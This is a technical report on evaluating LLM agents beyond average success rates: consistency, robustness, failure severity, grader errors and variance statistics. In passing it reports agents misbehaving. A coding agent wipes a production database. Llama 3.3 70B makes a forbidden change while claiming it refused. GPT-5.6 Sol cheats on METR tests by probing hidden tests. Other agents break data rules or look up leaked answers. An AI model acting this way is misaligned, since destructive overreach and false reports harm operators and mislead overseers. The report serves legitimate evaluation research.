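# Measuring Robustness and Failure Avoidance in LLM Agents Separately from Average Performance

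## What an average score hides about an agent

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, together with the software that runs it. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can itself open files, run code, fill in web forms or issue a refund. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. The model receives a partial view of its environment, such as a web page or the output of a command, then updates its memory, writes a plan and picks an action. The action changes the environment, and the result feeds into the next round. The paper points out that an invented fact can lead to a concrete failure when a model can act, whereas a chatbot would only have produced incorrect text.

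A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another, so anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. A run is an agent's complete attempt at one task, and the grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent receives a real problem report from a public software project and edits the code. The grader is a set of automated tests, and the run succeeds if the tests that failed before the edit now pass and the others still pass. For an agent that books flights, Anthropic recommends checking the database for the reservation,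 since the agent may report a booking that does not exist.

Each run thus ends as a 1 or a 0. The mean success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. Papers and leaderboards usually report it as accuracy or pass@1. Each task has its own task success probability, the chance that the agent succeeds on that task in a fresh run. It might be 90% on one task and 50% on another. For N tasks with success probabilities p₁ to p_N, the mean success rate estimates (p₁ + … + p_N)/N. Most researchers make that estimate from a single run per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026).

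### Why runs of the same task differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token. The computers that serve the model split the arithmetic between processors and process several requests together, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Tools also add variation because their timing and responses can change.

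These small differences grow in an agent because every token becomes part of what the model reads next. One different word early on can lead to a different file, a different diagnosis and a different repair. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 60,000 runs. Repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. An unchanged agent's benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten passes, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this range applies only to tasks, models and conditions of that kind.

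Scores can vary much more on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but Qwen's inconsistency and Doubao's repeated low scores already look like problems that need different fixes.

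### Three agents with the same score

Take a benchmark of ten tasks and three imaginary agents, each of which succeeds in 80% of its runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success probability | 100% on eight tasks, 0% on two | 80% on every task | 100% on eight tasks, 0% on two |
| Mean success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| What a failure leaves behind | an unfinished task | an unfinished task | destroyed data |

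If an evaluator runs each agent once per task, agents A and C score eight out of ten every time. Agent B scores eight on average, and exactly eight in about 30% of passes through the benchmark. A reported score of eight could therefore come from any of the three. The usual error bar doesn't distinguish them either, because the variance of 0-or-1 outcomes depends only on their mean (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). A score of eight has a standard error of about 13 percentage points for all three agents.

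Running the same ten tasks a second time will almost always distinguish A from B. Agent A will fail the same two tasks again, while Agent B has only about a 2% chance of repeating its exact pattern of successes and failures. But no number of repeats will distinguish C from A, because the grader records a 0 for both an unfinished task and a wiped database, so the difference is lost before the scores are averaged.

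Deploying Agent A is mostly a matter of deciding which tasks to give it. If the operator knows which two tasks fail, a person can do those and the agent can do the rest. Running A again on a failed task wastes money. The risk is that the failed tasks may be more common in real use than in the test. If they make up half of real requests, A succeeds in 50% of runs, while B would still succeed in 80%.

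Agent B's failures are not confined to particular tasks, so removing a task would not eliminate them. Every user sees a failure one time in five, and B completes a job that needs all ten tasks in sequence without a failure only 11% of the time. Unless there is an easy and reliable way to recognise bad results, those failures reach the customer. If there is one, B can retry failed tasks, and if attempts are independent, a second try raises the success rate to 96% and a third to over 99%.

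With Agent C, the decision depends on facts that a success rate doesn't include, such as whether the agent's credentials allow deletion and whether it can reach the backups. An operator can withhold the two dangerous tasks only after learning which they are, and learning this in live use means losing data. Agents like C exist. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that the outage lasted about 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later. A pass/fail grader would have given that run a zero, the same score as any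 other failure.

The contrast between A and B also appears in data from language models, though the models were answering questions, not acting as agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a case in *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table questions, the models' results varied less across attempts at the same question and more from one question to the next, a pattern closer to Agent A's. The logic questions showed the opposite pattern.

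### Consistency, robustness, failure avoidance and tail failure

Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes are when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Agents A and C are perfectly consistent, but B is not. Consistency alone doesn't mean an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every run is also perfectly consistent.

Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change, such as when an instruction is reworded, a database field is renamed, or a tool times out. The table above doesn't measure robustness because each agent was tested on only one version of each task.

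Failure avoidance means keeping bad outcomes rare and mild, including by stopping, asking for help or declining to act. If C learned to stop and ask for help on its two bad tasks, it would be far safer, but its mean success rate would stay at 80%.

A tail failure is an outcome among the worst few per cent of runs, whether it is rare, severe or both. Agent C's tail failures are easy to find because it destroys data in a fifth of its runs. If an agent destroyed data in only one run out of a thousand, those runs would lower its mean success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

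Papers define "reliability" and "robustness" differently. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "reliability" to cover consistency and robustness, and its definition of robustness includes the ability to recover when a tool fails or a web page changes during a run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, adding predictability and the severity of failures. Two papers that both report better robustness may have changed quite different things about the task, so a reader has to check what each one changed before comparing them.

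### Averaging over runs, over tasks and over conditions

A single benchmark score can involve three separate averages, and each conceals something different.

Averaging over runs of one task gives the task success probability but hides the individual runs, including those that most need inspection. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, then scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on the file meant for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread between the agents' average scores. Someone who saw only the averages would have had no reason to suspect that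 any run had broken the rules.

Averaging over tasks hides where the failures sit. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity to pull the two apart:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance within a task

The variance of 0.16 is entirely between tasks for Agent A, whose result on any given task never changes, and entirely within tasks for Agent B. Repeating runs reduces the uncertainty that comes from variation within tasks, but not the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen. An evaluator who runs A's ten tasks a thousand times will know its score on those ten exactly, but will have learned little about its score on another ten. NIST therefore separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that a difference between two models can be statistically significant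 for the first but not the second.

Averaging over conditions is the least visible of the three, because many benchmarks use only one wording of each task, one version of each tool, and one snapshot of the data. Their scores give no evidence about other conditions. If an evaluator does test several conditions and pools them, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs with the original instructions and 70% with reworded ones scores 80%, the same as an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs with either wording. The flight-delay experiment shows how much the choice of condition can affect results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first scored the finished programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the evaluation data the agents had worked with. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

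### When the mean is the right summary

The mean success rate is useful because one run per task is enough to estimate it, and anyone with the same tasks and grader can use it to compare a new agent with an old one. It also shows real progress. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a year, a change far too large for run-to-run noise to explain. The other measures should be reported alongside it, because an agent that refuses every task would still count as consistent, robust and harmless.

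If every success is worth a fixed amount v and every failure loses a fixed amount c, the mean success rate p determines the average value of a run. That value is pv − (1 − p)c, so an operator with a stable mix of tasks has no reason on this basis to prefer A to B. If failures are also independent of one another, the total is easy to forecast, and a thousand runs of Agent B will usually produce between 775 and 825 successes. A tool that drafts code for a programmer to review comes close to these conditions because its failures are mild, the programmer can discard them, and one bad draft does not make the next more likely.

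The argument fails when any of those conditions fails. For Agent C, the cost c includes a lost database. If a success is worth 1 and a failure costs 50, the average run loses 9.2. At the same success rate, a failure cost of 1 would give an average gain of 0.6. Failures that share a cause are not independent. A renamed field can break every run on the same morning, and the thousand-run forecast is then of little use for predicting that day's results. An irreversible failure can also end the operation before later successes can offset the loss.

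Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that a high average score does not make these distinctions unimportant for agents that act alone where the stakes are high. They consider the objection that an operator might tolerate completely unpredictable failures if an agent succeeded 99% of the time, but they think these agents need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that LLM agents are on course to reach that level, though they present both claims as judgements still to be tested. They accept much more unreliability in tools whose output a person reviews.

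## Deciding what counts as a failure and how much it matters

A pass/fail grader gives Agent C's destroyed data the same failing grade as an unfinished job, so the first step is to list the possible outcomes before any run and choose a grader that can tell them apart. Five outcomes cover most of what can happen when an agent acts for someone else. The examples here are for an airline's customer-service agent.

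| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent moves the passenger to the requested flight, within the airline's rules |
| Harmless failure | The agent gives up, and the booking stays as it was |
| Declined task | The agent refuses, or hands the request to a person |
| Rule violation | The agent changes a booking without checking who is asking |
| Irreversible harm | The agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket, and someone else buys the seat |

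Declining a task can be a success or a failure, depending on the request. An agent should refuse a refund that the airline's policy forbids, but not a routine seat change. The evaluator has to decide in advance which tasks the agent should decline.

An agent can also break a rule in a run that succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. This caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but the next caller may have guessed the reference. The evaluator should record the task result and any violation separately, so that a run can count as both a success and a violation.

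Writing the list first also stops anyone from later changing what counts as a failure. In the flight-delay experiment described earlier, the seven highest-scoring runs had all broken the rules on data. An evaluator who decides only afterwards whether such runs count can pick whichever answer gives the better result.

### Checking what the agent changed

An agent's own account of a run is weak evidence of whether the agent caused harm. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Every run began with a fresh database. After the run, a program that used no language model compared the whole database with its starting state and labelled any irreversible change outside the task's scope as damage. A wrong result within the agent's authority counted as a safe failure.

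"Irreversible" has two meanings in this scheme. Some actions, such as deleting a record, can't be undone with the agent's tools. Others are easy to reverse in the database but break a rule that governs the act itself. For example, one task requires a review board's approval before a change, so the agent should stop and wait. If it makes the change anyway, resetting the field afterwards doesn't alter the fact that it acted without approval.

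In 12 of 16 runs on that task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A grader that relied on the declaration would have recorded those runs as "declined task". A judge that also read the agent's tool calls might have noticed the change. Khurdi had expected agents in general to behave this way, but withdrew the claim when other models caused damage openly. A criterion written before those tests required the withdrawal.

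The benchmark's own checker also missed much of the damage. Three models that Khurdi had held back until the criteria were final caused damage in 20 runs of the approval task, and the checker passed 18 of them. Across all seven models with reported damage on the task, it passed 19 of 39 damaging runs. The checker tested whether a support incident was open again and whether the change was still at the right stage, but the agents had edited descriptions, plans and notes elsewhere. Some operators would call an edited note a nuisance rather than damage, which is a reason to define in writing what counts as damage.

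Khurdi built the tasks to provoke damage, so the damage rates are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Whatever the rates, a checker that checks only the fields the task is supposed to change won't detect harm to any other field.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Applying this definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known mix of demands and a known range of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that all three are so far missing for LLM agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, it can encounter web pages and requests that nobody anticipated, and the software around it keeps changing.

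The study measures four properties that recur in the safety standards of older industries: consistency, robustness, predictability, and safety. Consistency corresponds to the aviation requirement that flight-critical software behave the same way every time. Robustness corresponds to the requirement that aircraft equipment keep working through extreme temperatures and vibration. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence warns of failure, and it corresponds to nuclear engineers' practice of modeling the ways a reactor can fail and estimating their probabilities in advance. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the consequences are, which covers much of what this report means by failure avoidance. The study does not cover deliberate attacks on the agent.

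The preprint of February 2026 covered 14 models released over 18 months. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later in 2026 covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested each model on two benchmarks:

- GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The grader compares the agent's short answer with a stored one. The team used 165 of the questions, a part of the benchmark known as the validation split.
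- τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The team used 26 airline tasks.

The agents attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model had that setting. The team also reran the tasks with reworded instructions, tool faults and altered data formats. It calculated twelve metrics from these runs, then averaged the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score.

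Reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports the same pattern for the newest models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker also describes a correction to the preprint's formula for outcome consistency.

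The trends in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because their scales differ. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.85. Even a poor agent has a high reliability score, because failing every run counts as consistent and robustness compares an agent only with its own normal performance. Reliability therefore has less room to rise than accuracy.

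It is fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. Between those two agents, the failure rate falls from 83.3% to 20.0%, or to about a quarter. The shortfall in reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.15, or to about half. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than it does on the raw scores. The size of the gap also depends on giving the three dimensions equal weight, which the team acknowledges is a subjective choice.

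Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. They answer the objection that accuracy will therefore eventually take care of reliability by arguing that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### How severity scores work

To score safety, the Princeton team gave the record of each run to another language model, GPT-4o, with a list of rules. For τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong payments, exposure of personal data, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who push for exceptions. GPT-4o also rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and the team converted these ratings into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a task involved several violations, only the worst counted.

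Princeton's *Methodology* then defines risk as a product:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity when there is a violation

The safety score is 1 minus the risk. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and breaks a rule on six of them, with four violations of low severity, one of medium and one of high. The probability of a violation is 0.06, and the average severity is (4 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/6, or about 0.42. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.025, so the safety score is 0.975.

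Separating the frequency of violations from their severity is useful because the two can call for different remedies. An agent with frequent, mild violations may need clearer instructions, while one with rare, severe violations may need to lose access to certain tools.

The weights deserve as much attention as the formula. The judge's instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion makes them medium severity. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 all become low. Only ratings above 8, such as those for destructive operations and lost data, get the full weight of 1, so one permanent loss of data counts the same as four wrong outputs.

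Few operators would accept that exchange rate. An operator who knows how much money a failure loses or how many hours it takes to repair should use those figures instead of the standard weights. Khurdi assigned dollar values to damage on five of the 20 tasks, where the database contained prices.

Counting only the worst violation also ignores how far the damage spreads, as does Khurdi's severity scale. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 support cases it should not have touched, and the run still got a low severity score because reassigning a case is a low-severity action. Khurdi had no defensible way to weigh the extent of damage against its kind and considered it wrong to invent one after seeing the results, so the scale stayed unchanged. An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording the number of affected records next to the severity.

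### Does the risk product hide disasters?

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because severe violations are rare. An average could therefore hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so a gain elsewhere can't offset a decline in safety.

The risk product has the same weakness because it is also an average. An agent with a 10% chance of an outcome with severity 0.1 has a risk of 0.01, and so does an agent with a 1% chance of an outcome with severity 1. Both would have a safety score of 0.99, although the first causes a minor problem in one run in ten and the second causes a disaster in one run in a hundred. With the study's own weights, a 4% chance of a low-severity violation counts the same as a 1% chance of a high-severity one.

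The tracker contains milder examples. Two of its agents have the same safety score of 0.98, but one broke a rule on about 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.29, and the other on about 3% with an average severity of 0.56. Anyone choosing between them would want to know that the second agent's violations were nearly twice as severe.

Using the product is reasonable when losses are small, numerous and measured in the same unit. An airline that issues thousands of refunds, for example, can budget for the average overpayment. Using it is not reasonable when a single outcome is too large to absorb. In its discussion of safety metrics, the 2026 review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

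When severity has a heavy tail, the measured average depends on whether the test happened to include a catastrophe. Running each of 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs. If an agent has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying data on each run, the test has only a 12% chance of including such a failure. In the other 88% of tests, data destruction adds nothing to the measured risk.

Aviation offers a better model for reporting. Regulators sort failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and set a maximum probability for each, which is about one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures. An agent evaluation can't support a figure that small, but it can also report failures by severity, giving the number of runs in each class, the total number of runs and a description of the worst outcome. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among a stated worst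 fraction of runs, can supplement these counts.

### Grading errors that look like agent failures

All of these measures depend on the grader being right. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that follows the airline's policy correctly can fail such a task. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26.

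Removing faulty tasks can change the score substantially. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o agent's mean success rate on the airline tasks was 42.4% on the full set, 55.3% without the tasks whose answer keys were wrong, and 60.0% when tasks with faulty user instructions were also removed. Part of the rise could be because the remaining tasks were easier, but an 18-point difference is larger than many reported gaps between models.

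Repeating runs doesn't remove this kind of error. A wrong answer key rejects the correct solution every time, so the task looks like one of Agent A's two permanent failures. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full τ-bench set with the 26 clean tasks, accuracy was higher on the clean tasks for all agents. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve.

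Graders can also pass runs that achieved nothing. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the correct solution to 24 airline tasks leaves the database unchanged, as *Veritas* (2026) reports. The grader can't distinguish a correct run on these tasks from an agent that does nothing at all. (The matching number is a coincidence, and these are not the 24 faulty tasks in the original benchmark.)

Two simple checks can find many such problems before the test. The evaluator submits the benchmark's own reference solution, which should pass, and then runs an agent that does nothing, which should fail unless inaction is correct. When *Veritas* tried reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 22 of 66 failed their own tests and another ten produced no verdict. *Veritas* attributed these results to the way the tasks ran on its computers and excluded them. Without the check, the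 22 failures would have looked like the agent's mistakes.

The Princeton team found errors in both directions when it audited its GAIA scaffold. Agents could reach the correct answers in three ways, and the team closed each one:

- The folder that held a task's input file also contained the answer. The team removed the answers from the files.
- The paths of attached files included the name "GAIA", which told the agent which benchmark it was taking. The team removed the name.
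- Copies of the benchmark were available online, and agents often went straight to them. The team blocked access to the common ones.

The same audit found faults that caused agents to fail. A missing software component made every task with an Excel file impossible, and agents had a function for opening files but none for writing them. A success rate from the old scaffold therefore reflected leaked answers and broken tools as well as the agent's ability.

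### When grading errors outnumber failures

Grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct runs. In 1,000 runs there will be about 10 real failures and 20 false ones, so the recorded failure rate will be 3%, and two thirds of the recorded failures will be grading errors. If a developer then halves the agent's true failure rate to 0.5%, the recorded rate falls only to 2.5%, a change that sampling noise could easily hide. For an agent that fails in 40% of runs, the same grader would add just over one percentage point to the recorded rate.

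An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true failure rate = (recorded failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and the miss rate is the share of failed runs that it passes. These rates are hard to measure precisely enough. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 1.5% instead of 2%, the same recorded result would imply a true failure rate of about 1.5% instead of about 1%. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes around 3,000 correct runs with known answers.

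Reading the failures usually takes less work, and in the example there are only about 30. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a procedure for doing this on τ-bench. The researchers had two language models follow the procedure and compared the results with manual reviews. The reviewer uses the full record of a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key to check whether the agent complied with the policy. Where the policy is ambiguous, small departures count as compliant. The reviewer also checks for faults in the benchmark, which occur when the answer key contradicts the policy or requires data that the agent's tools never returned.

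Reading only the failed runs can remove false alarms but can't find failures that the grader passed, so it can only raise an agent's score. It would have missed Khurdi's 18 damaging runs, because the checker had marked them all as successes. The evaluator should also read a random sample of passed runs, and every passed run in which the agent used a tool that can delete, pay or send.

### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

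Sometimes the grader works as designed, but it is hard to decide what the result means. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the figure doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

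METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating runs.

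| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. This gap is partly due to the test suite. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few runs on long tasks can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

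Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the run assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats more on hard ones.

For someone deciding whether to use the model, cheating can be worse than an ordinary failure because the result looks finished. It belongs under "rule violation" in the list of outcomes, with its own count next to the score under each treatment. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the count depends on the test as well as the model.

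METR judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models in software and research tasks. That evidence included benchmark scores from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

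## Repeating runs and finding the sources of variation

Two runs of a benchmark can have the same average and still differ on individual tasks. In FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 searched the web and gave a probability for each of 1,367 questions about future events. FutureSearch used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agent scored 0.130 on each of two runs through the same questions.

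One question was whether the lower house of Brazil's parliament would pass a long-delayed environmental bill by the end of the year. In the first run, the agent spent its 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure, and forecast 30%. In the second, the agent ran a broader search and learned that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and needed a success to show there. The agent forecast 35%, and the bill passed.

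Five points is a small difference, and FutureSearch chose the question as an illustration. But averaging the two Opus runs with one run each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a score of 0.125, better than any of the four alone, which is only possible if the forecasts disagreed. FutureSearch doesn't give a score for the average of the two Opus runs, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was between them and how much was between different models.

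### What to hold fixed and what to let vary

Repeated runs measure consistency only if the conditions stay the same. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment, with no memory of earlier runs and with the same instructions, tools and budget. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run its own isolated software environment, a limit of 40 trial programs and a fixed amount of processor time. In the main experiment they also ran every combination of agent and model on every machine, so a slow machine could not disadvantage one agent.

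An evaluator can't keep a model exactly the same between runs when it runs on someone else's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could specify the model's name, but the provider could still change the software and hardware behind it. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a test of how stable models' reasoning is, most providers either offer no control over the random seed or don't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes. Alternating the runs of two agents is therefore a safer way to compare them than testing one this week and the other next week.

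Anything that varies in ordinary use should also vary in the main test, including the model's random sampling, the load on the server and the wording of a simulated user's messages. Evaluators can run separate tests to isolate the effect of each factor.

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The model draws a different word | Compare the normal temperature with temperature 0 |
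| Server arithmetic | Rounding changes with the other requests on the server | Use batch-invariant inference, which removes this dependence |
| Environment | A page loads late, or a search returns a new result | Replay recorded responses for as long as the agent takes the same actions |
| Simulated user | The user's model words a request differently | Use a fixed script |
| Grader | A language-model judge changes its verdict | Grade the same runs again |

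*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, tests how consistent its language-model judge is. Rerunning everything three times, with a new environment and a new simulated user each time, gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Grading one fixed set of runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively. We can't tell from these figures whether the agent or the judge added more noise, because the models had different settings in the two tests and three repeats give only a rough standard deviation. Still, the results show that a language-model judge can add about as much noise as the agent.

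*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. Setting it to 0 throughout, for example, can produce a different agent from the one people will use. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold, its mean success rate was 31.4% at the recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between passes was 1.0 point at both settings, so the lower temperature made the agent much worse without making its score steadier.

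It did make runs diverge later, moving the median position of the first differing token from 5 to 56. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to part of the web framework Django. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it went straight to one file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

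### The variance of a mean score

Suppose an evaluator draws N tasks at random from a large population and runs each one R times. The success rate on a given task can differ from the population average because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because the runs were lucky or unlucky.

The variance from the choice of task is the spread of the task success probabilities, Var(p). A single run of a task with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging R independent runs divides this by R. The two parts add, and averaging over N independent tasks divides both by N:

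variance of the mean score = Var(p) / N + average of p(1 − p) / (N × R)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For Agents A and B from the earlier example, suppose the task population has the same mix as the ten-task benchmark. Agent A then always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between tasks | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average variance within a task | 0 | 0.16 |
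| Standard error, 50 tasks, one run each | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Standard error, 50 tasks, five runs each | 5.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error, 250 tasks, one run each | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

Repeating the 50 tasks makes B's score more precise but not A's. Running 250 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs and makes both scores more precise. For estimating a mean, a run on a new task is always at least as useful as another run on an old one, but only repeated runs show which agent is consistent.

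For the score on those 50 tasks alone, the first term of the formula disappears.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks use the same database, an agent that misreads the database may fail all ten, so they carry less information than ten unrelated tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error that accounts for such groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are also unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the extreme case, if an agent passes all 50 tasks, the usual estimate of its standard error is zero, which would mean that it could never fail.

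### Choosing the number of tasks and runs

How much repetition helps depends on how the variance divides between the two terms. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Because results varied so little within problems, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's error bar by only 14%.

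In the same study, treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results gave an interval that was about half the correct width for estimating performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for performance on those 99. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

These models each wrote a program in a single step, at a low temperature of 0.3. Agents that work over many steps may vary more within a task, and the SWE-bench data from Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate. DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a mean success rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. With 500 tasks, that implies an average within-task variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so roughly half of it is within tasks, and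 repeating each task indefinitely could narrow the error bar by 29%. For Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, the same calculation gives a quarter of the variance within tasks and a possible narrowing of 14%, the same as for the median model in the programming study.

The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between tasks. It is 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it for agent benchmarks, after finding that stability varied with task difficulty and model capability.

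Cost matters too, because someone has to write and check each new task. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per task that makes the mean most precise for a fixed budget:

best number of runs = √[(variance within tasks × cost of a task) / (variance between tasks × cost of a run)]

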